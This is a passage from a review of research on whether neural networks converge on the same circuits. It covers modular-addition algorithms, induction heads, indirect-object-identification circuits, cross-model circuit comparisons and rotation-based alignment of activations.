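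A transformer's attention step normally learns how much weight to give each input, but Zhong and colleagues fixed these weights in one network so that both inputs, a and b, counted equally. When they isolated a single circle in this network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%. In a network with ordinary attention, the score of the correct answer showed no clear dependence on a − b, which is what the Clock algorithm predicts. Other networks ran several imperfect versions of the Pizza algorithm in parallel or did not arrange the numbers in a circle at all. If Zhong and colleagues are right, even networks with the same features and training data can have different circuits.

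Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, dispute this. They studied 703 trained networks and analysed all neurons with the same frequency together. Networks with fixed and ordinary attention were almost indistinguishable. In both, the sums entering the first layer of neurons formed the disc of midpoints that characterises the Pizza. The same disc appeared in a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues published. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

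One design that receives the two inputs side by side instead of added together did differ. Its first layer keeps the two positions on the circle separate, and the sums form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still put this network in the same class as the others, because a linear projection turns the torus into the disc.

### Is the common algorithm too abstract?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes the Clock and the Pizza as two versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem implies that a number's remainders after division by 7 and by 13 determine the number modulo 91. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 with the remainders 3 and 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a coset, a set of evenly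 spaced numbers, and the two cosets share one number.

A prime modulus such as 59 has no useful cosets. McCracken and colleagues therefore define approximate cosets, sets of numbers that lie close together on the circle once it is reordered to suit a neuron's frequency. Each neuron is active on one such set, and combining a few frequencies identifies the answer. They modelled the sum entering each first-layer neuron as one wave in a plus one wave in b, in plain networks and transformers with up to four layers. Replacing the neurons with these waves left accuracy intact across a wide range of training settings, although later layers of transformers needed more complicated waves.

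Descriptions this abstract could make universality trivially true. All networks that add correctly modulo n fit the description "adds modulo n", but a shared description is informative only if a trained network could fail to fit it. Putting the disc and the torus in one class is a step toward a description that uninformative.

The account of McCracken and colleagues meets this condition because it predicts how many frequencies a network will learn. Suppose that a network uses m frequencies chosen at random. They prove that, with probability at least p, the correct answer beats every other by more than a fraction δ of its own score if

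m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2p)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

With p = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, five frequencies are enough for n = 59 and nine for n = 5,900. The required number grows only with the logarithm of n. The theorem proves that this many are sufficient but doesn't guarantee that training will find them, so McCracken and colleagues counted the frequencies in trained networks. The counts closely followed a logarithmic curve across prime and composite moduli spanning several orders of magnitude.

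Plain networks with one hidden layer and a separate input for each number, rather than a learned encoding, are an exception and use about n/2 frequencies. Adding a layer or a learned encoding sharply reduces the number, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why. Their prediction covers only how many frequencies a network learns, and which ones it learns still varies. A successful prediction therefore supports weak universality but doesn't change the case against strong universality.

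They conjecture that approximate cosets will explain networks trained on any group. For permutations, however, they rely on the coset account of Stander and colleagues, which gave no accuracy guarantee when Wu and colleagues tested it. They do not examine the groups in between.

### What training decides and what it leaves to chance

Two theoretical papers from 2026 try to derive the choice of representations from the training process itself. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, consider networks with one hidden layer that combine a sequence of s group elements. They prove that such a network learns irreducible representations one at a time, and that the next is always the remaining one with the largest value of

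‖x̂[ρ]‖^(s+1) / (C·d)^((s−1)/2)

Here ‖x̂[ρ]‖ measures how strongly the representation ρ is present in the vector x that encodes the inputs, and d is the dimension of ρ. C is 1 if ρ is real and 2 if it is complex. When all representations are equally present in the encoding, the formula favours lower-dimensional ones. It favours a one-dimensional real representation over a four-dimensional one by a factor of 2 with two inputs and 16 with five. Marchetti and colleagues call this a form of strong universality. They suggest that Chughtai and colleagues had trouble seeing the order because the effect is small with two inputs.

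The proof assumes starting weights close to zero, neurons with a polynomial response, squared error as the loss, and training on all possible sequences at once. It also assumes that neurons stay with the representation they first become active for, and that no two representations tie in the formula. Under these conditions, the encoding and the group determine the order in which the network learns representations, and a wide enough network eventually learns every representation present in the encoding, so the random seed has little effect. But if each group element has its own input, the two four-dimensional representations of S5 tie, so the formula can't explain why networks prefer the standard one.

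*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the seed a larger role. It proves that, with two inputs, every neuron almost surely settles on a single irreducible representation, along with its complex conjugate if different. This is consistent with the S5 network, which has separate neurons for the sign and standard representations. In the paper's model, neurons square their input sums, and the network trains on the complete table of inputs and answers. The theorem concerns an approximation to training that holds only while the network's scores are so small that all answers are about equally likely.

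The random starting weights determine which representation a neuron settles on. For modular addition and other groups in which the order of combining elements doesn't matter, He and colleagues prove that all nontrivial representations are equally likely. In their experiment with S4, the group of rearrangements of four objects, neurons settled more often on higher-dimensional representations. They attribute this to the starting weights, which on average contain more of those representations.

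This bias is the opposite of the one that Marchetti and colleagues derived, although the two do not strictly contradict each other. Marchetti and colleagues describe the order in which a whole network acquires representations when its weights start near zero. He and colleagues count how many neurons end up with each representation when the weights start at a fixed size. The 50 networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained on S5 fit the bias towards low dimensions better, since none of them learned the largest representation, which has six dimensions. But neither proof covers the combination of conditions in those networks: they learned from only part of the table, their neurons turned negative sums into zero, and their training included weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero.

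## Comparing circuits in language and vision models

Nobody knows in advance which algorithms language and vision models use, so researchers have to find a circuit by experiment in each model before comparing them. Most of these studies also work with larger parts than "Zoom In" described. Each attention layer in a transformer contains several heads, which move information from earlier tokens to the current one. MLP blocks, which are groups of neurons, process each token separately. Heads and blocks add their outputs to the residual stream, where later heads and blocks can use them. In a language model, "circuit" usually means a set of whole heads and blocks and the connections between them.

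### Induction heads

An induction head continues a sequence that has occurred before. Suppose that a text contains "Mrs Potter" and the model has just reached "Mrs" again. Two heads in different layers then work together:

1. At every token, the earlier head adds information about the preceding token. The position of "Potter" now carries the information that "Mrs" came before it.
2. At the second "Mrs", the later head (the induction head) attends to positions whose preceding token matches the current one. Here that is the position of "Potter".
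3. The induction head copies "Potter" forward, which makes it more likely as the next token.

The rule works for any pair of tokens, so Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) tested for it with repeated sequences of random tokens in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They examined 34 transformers, ranging from one layer to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters, with one training run each. Induction heads formed abruptly, early in training, in models of every size with more than one layer. A standard one-layer model cannot build the circuit because step 2 needs the output of step 1. When the researchers changed the architecture so that a head could match on the preceding token directly, even one-layer models suddenly got better at using earlier text, as models normally do when induction heads form. Small models trained only on books developed in the same way as those trained on a broader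 mix.

Induction heads are defined by their behaviour, which different circuits can produce. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second mechanism in GPT-2. In this mechanism, the earlier head attends from the second "Mrs" to the first and copies the first one's position. The induction head moves that position forward by one and attends to the token there, which is again "Potter". The models they trained could not use this method, because those models do not add positions to the residual stream. A count of induction heads would not distinguish the two circuits.

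*Towards Universality* (2024) describes an induction circuit in Mamba, a language model architecture without attention heads. The circuit is structurally analogous to the one in transformers apart from some details, though the comparison is only qualitative. Among transformers, *Successor Heads* (2023) identifies attention heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, and describes this as evidence for a weak form of universality.

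### The same algorithm in different heads

Longer circuits can differ between models in more ways. The most studied one performs indirect object identification (IOI), which means completing sentences such as "After John and Mary reached the shop, John handed a glass to" with "Mary". Kevin Wang and others described this circuit in GPT-2 Small in 2022. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Inhibition heads use this information to steer the attention of name-mover heads away from "John", and the name-mover heads copy the remaining name to the output.

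In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed the circuits for indirect object identification (IOI) and three other tasks through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For each step of the IOI circuit, they measured the effect of the heads thought to supply it as a share of the effect of all heads that could influence it. These shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that produce the final answer. They stayed stable once the circuit had formed and were also high in the larger models.

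The heads that carried out the steps changed during training. In Pythia-160M, one head in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at 30 billion. The model's main successor head lost its role near the end of training, as a head in layer 11 took it up. Performance on the tasks held steady through such changes. A claim that a particular head does a particular job is therefore too specific even for one model over time. It makes even less sense across models because, as Trott points out in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, a head's number within its layer is arbitrary.

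The algorithm also varied a little. The circuit in Pythia-160M has no duplicate-token heads, which the larger models use to detect the repeated name. Copy-suppression heads, which lower the probability of words that have already appeared, help with the task in Pythia but hurt performance in GPT-2 Small. Tigges and colleagues studied only one family of models, which share an architecture and training setup. They also warn that harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms.

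### One circuit for two tasks

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) asked whether a model uses the same circuit for different tasks. They first found that GPT-2 Medium also has the IOI circuit, with minor differences from the one in GPT-2 Small. They then examined Colored Objects, a task in which the model reads about, for example, a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and has to name the pencil's colour.

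| Step | IOI | Colored Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a repetition | Duplicate-token and induction heads respond to the second "John" | Largely the same heads respond to the second "pencil" |
| Direct attention | Inhibition heads steer attention away from "John" | Content-gatherer heads pass on which object the question is about |
| Copy the answer | Mover heads copy "Mary" | Largely the same heads copy "blue" |

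The most important 2% of heads for each task made up 32 heads in total, and 25 of them (78%) belonged to both circuits. Three inhibition heads and one head that lowers the probability of the wrong name appeared only in the IOI circuit, and three content gatherers appeared only in the other circuit.

Merullo and colleagues also tested how the inhibition heads and mover heads interact. GPT2-Medium answers 49.6% of the Colored Objects questions correctly, and its inhibition heads spread their attention over all the colours. When the researchers forced the four heads specific to IOI to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%. The mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the IOI circuit. This intervention requires knowing the answer, so it is not a practical fix, but it shows that the connection between inhibition heads and mover heads works for both tasks.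 The overlap between the two circuits could not show this on its own.

Merullo and colleagues note that circuits for different tasks do not always overlap, since the circuit for comparing years in GPT-2 Small has almost nothing in common with the IOI circuit. Circuits seem less separate in newer models. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which covers Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 models, reports that removing one task's circuit damages performance on another task about as much as removing the other task's own circuit does. If circuits overlap this much in general, high overlap between two tasks is weak evidence that they share a specific algorithm. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) concludes from the earlier work that reuse can occur, but that researchers should not assume either reuse or its absence in a new setting.

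Reuse within a model also differs from the claim in "Zoom In". GPT2-Medium has one set of heads for all its tasks, so two tasks can share heads without any convergence between networks. Universality across tasks would require networks trained separately for different purposes to develop the same circuit.

### Separate searches and shared dictionaries

*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) described the findings on circuit universality as mixed. Comparisons from 2026 have not resolved the disagreement.

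*Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026, studies how models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters compare numbers. Qwen models of different sizes had highly consistent circuits, in which a few attention heads supplied the relevant information. In other families, the information emerged much earlier and was spread over many components. *Beyond Patching* (2026) found a similar contrast in smaller models. Two attention heads did most of the number comparison in GPT-2 Small, while Pythia-160M used five heads and an MLP block that also helped match verbs to their subjects.

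The attention architecture may explain part of such differences. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compared Pythia with Qwen2.5, which uses grouped query attention, a design in which several heads share some of their weights. Circuits were far more concentrated and stable in Qwen2.5 than in Pythia models of comparable size. But the two families also differ in their training data and much else, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of attention.

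Results from vision models seem to point the other way. *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* (Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues, ICML 2026) compared the circuits that pairs of large vision models use to recognise a class of object, such as rabbits. The researchers trained one sparse dictionary on many layers of both models at once, then removed the features that each model did not need for a class. The features left in both circuits, typically a few hundred per pair, were enough to reach 89% to 98% of the full circuits' accuracy in both models. The researchers also transferred a class from one model to another without training the recipient.

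The methods could produce much of this difference. In the numerical comparison study, researchers looked for a circuit in each model separately, so nothing pushed the results to agree. They also described circuits by their heads and layers, so two models that compute the same intermediate quantities in different places could count as different. A shared dictionary avoids this problem because it can match features across layers. But its training favours descriptions that fit both models, so the 89% to 98% figure has the same limitation as the SharedSAE results for language models. A useful control would be to train such a dictionary on two models known to use different algorithms and measure how much common circuitry it finds.

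Even with a shared dictionary, the vision models used some of their common features differently. In each pair of models, hundreds of features were available to both but were kept in only one model's circuit. Thasarathan and colleagues attribute this to differences in how strongly each model weights the shared concepts. Models can therefore share features while having partly different circuits.

*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits for modular arithmetic in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama share 52% to 82% of their structure. It concludes that this is too little to call the circuits universal.

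### What transfers between two code models

Dividing the question into parts removes some of the disagreement. Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, compared Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B, two models trained to write programs. Programming languages have a fixed grammar, so Wilam could test the same 58 Python constructs and 57 Rust constructs in both models.

For each construct, such as a "for" loop, Wilam wrote many prompts that contained it and kept the neurons that were active on all of them. Other prompts contained the same keyword in a comment, a string or a variable name. The fraction of the kept neurons that did not respond to the keyword in these other prompts measures how much circuitry in the model is specific to the construct.

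The ranking of constructs by how much dedicated circuitry they have was largely similar across the models, with a rank correlation of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust, where 1 would mean the same order. But for both languages, the signal specific to a construct was clearest around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 in DeepSeek. For six Python keywords, including "import" and "break", the set of active neurons also grew sharply in Qwen's second and third layers, while in DeepSeek it stayed nearly empty until about layer 10. Wilam concludes that universality is a property of content and not of how the computation is organised.

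That is a broad conclusion from two models, and Wilam limits the claims to them. The design cannot show whether architecture, data or the random seed causes the differences in location. The evidence on content also supports less than the word "circuit" implies, because Wilam compares rankings of constructs, not the neurons or the weights between them. Two models could process every construct differently and still agree on the ranking because some keywords are more ambiguous than others. Wilam finds that this ambiguity strongly influences the measure.

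### How much circuits vary within one model

All these comparisons assume that a search recovers *the* circuit for a task. Makou, Niu and colleagues tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) by repeating the search in the same model. They used a copying task that induction heads can solve, in which the model has to predict D after A B C D … A B C. They divided the tokens into four groups by frequency and added a mixed control group. They searched three times per group in each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

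The search method, ACDC, starts with the whole model and removes connections that have little effect on the output. It found different circuits for different groups of tokens, and the circuits for rare tokens were larger. Other results suggest that the models still copy rare and common words in similar ways. Connections found only with one group of tokens also improved accuracy on the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers could also exchange internal activations between groups without disrupting the computation.

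Repeated searches on the same group of tokens also gave different circuits. A model often has several connections that can do the same job, and small differences in the input can determine which of them the search keeps. To check that their tests could detect real differences, Makou and colleagues trained small models to switch between two separate mechanisms depending on a cue. The tests distinguished these mechanisms correctly.

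Comparisons between models therefore need a baseline for how much circuits differ between repeated searches of the same model. If two searches in GPT-2 produced circuits that shared only 70% of their structure, a similarity of 70% between GPT-2 and Llama would be no evidence of different algorithms. The figures of 52% to 82% for modular arithmetic are hard to interpret without this baseline. The contrast between Qwen and other families looks larger than the variation between searches, since it concerns how early the information appears and how widely it is spread. But Makou and colleagues did not study such large models, so their results do not show how much searches would vary in them.

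How researchers test a circuit can also hide differences. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, even those the search removed. Makou and colleagues found that this inflated a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. They recommend keeping only the selected connections and testing each circuit under the conditions used to find the others. This is straightforward within one model but not between models, because a connection in one has no obvious counterpart in the other.

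### Matching models after a rotation

McCann (2026) proposes in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* that models trained from different seeds compute the same function in coordinates that differ by a rotation. McCann trained an SAE on one model's residual stream and applied it to another's, where it did worse than predicting the average activation. McCann then used a single batch of text to find the rotation that best aligned the two models' activations. After this rotation, the same SAE reconstructed the second model's activations almost as well as the first's. Across nine seeds of Pythia-70M, it explained 85% to 99% of the variance.

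The rotations look random. In a space with d dimensions, the squared distance between R and the identity matrix I, which leaves everything in place, is

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr(R)

The trace tr(R) is close to zero for a random rotation, so the distance should be about √(2d). Pythia-70M has 512 dimensions, so the expected distance is 32, and the measured distances were within 0.1% of this. The result fits de Varda and colleagues' finding that language models have only a weak common preference for particular axes in the residual stream.

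One of McCann's observations is harder to reconcile with this account. At intermediate points in the models, 98% of SAE features had a counterpart in the other model's SAE with a cosine similarity above 0.5. If the coordinates are unrelated, the same feature should point in different directions in the two models, and the SAEs should rarely match. McCann takes the high figure as a warning that matching directions do not establish that features are shared. The SAEs may have matched because they started from the same random weights.

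The evidence comes from small models. McCann studied Pythia-70M and a bracket-checking model with 104,448 parameters, and leaves tests on models above 10 billion parameters to future work. Aligning activations with the rotation is not enough to show that the circuits match. For the bracket model, McCann set thresholds in advance for comparing weights and the effects of removing components, and the comparisons between seeds did not meet them. After alignment, effects predicted from one seed correlated with those measured in another at only 0.52 to 0.69, well below the required 0.99.

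*Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) applied a related idea to six models from the GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with up to 32 billion parameters. It looked for small subspaces that a task depends on, rather than for heads. For IOI it found two, one at the repeated name and one at the end of the sentence, with 16 to 143 dimensions in total. Removing both reduced performance towards chance, and reversing either one made the model rank the wrong name above the right one.

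Schiffman then fitted a matrix that predicts the state of the later subspace from the earlier one. When Schiffman replaced the earlier state with that of a sentence with the other answer, each model's own matrix explained 77% of the resulting change on average. Another model's matrix still explained 60% once the two models' activations were aligned, and 0% when the alignment was shuffled. This is good evidence that different model families share part of an algorithm. It is consistent with findings that they use different heads, because the matrix summarises everything that happens between the two subspaces, whichever components do it.

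### Has anyone compared the weights?

"Zoom In" asked for corresponding features in several layers of each model, connected by the same weights. Induction heads in small language models without MLP blocks come closest to meeting this standard. Olsson and colleagues could read the mechanism of these heads from the weights. One product of weight matrices compares the current token with the token before each earlier position, and another copies the token the head attends to into the output. All the induction heads they had analysed in these models contained both products. But the models had closely related designs, and the researchers could not extend the analysis to models with MLP blocks.

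No comparison of larger models meets the standard. Tigges et al. and Merullo et al. measured how attention heads affect one another, which tests the steps of an algorithm but not the weights that implement them. Schiffman's matrix is fitted to activations, not taken from the weights. Thasarathan et al. report which shared features each circuit keeps, but not whether the same weights connect those features in both models.

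Induction heads are unusually easy to compare across models because their circuit starts and ends with tokens, which are known in every model. Most other circuits connect features that each model learns separately. Researchers have to match those features across models before they can compare the weights that connect them, so any doubt about the features also applies to the circuit.
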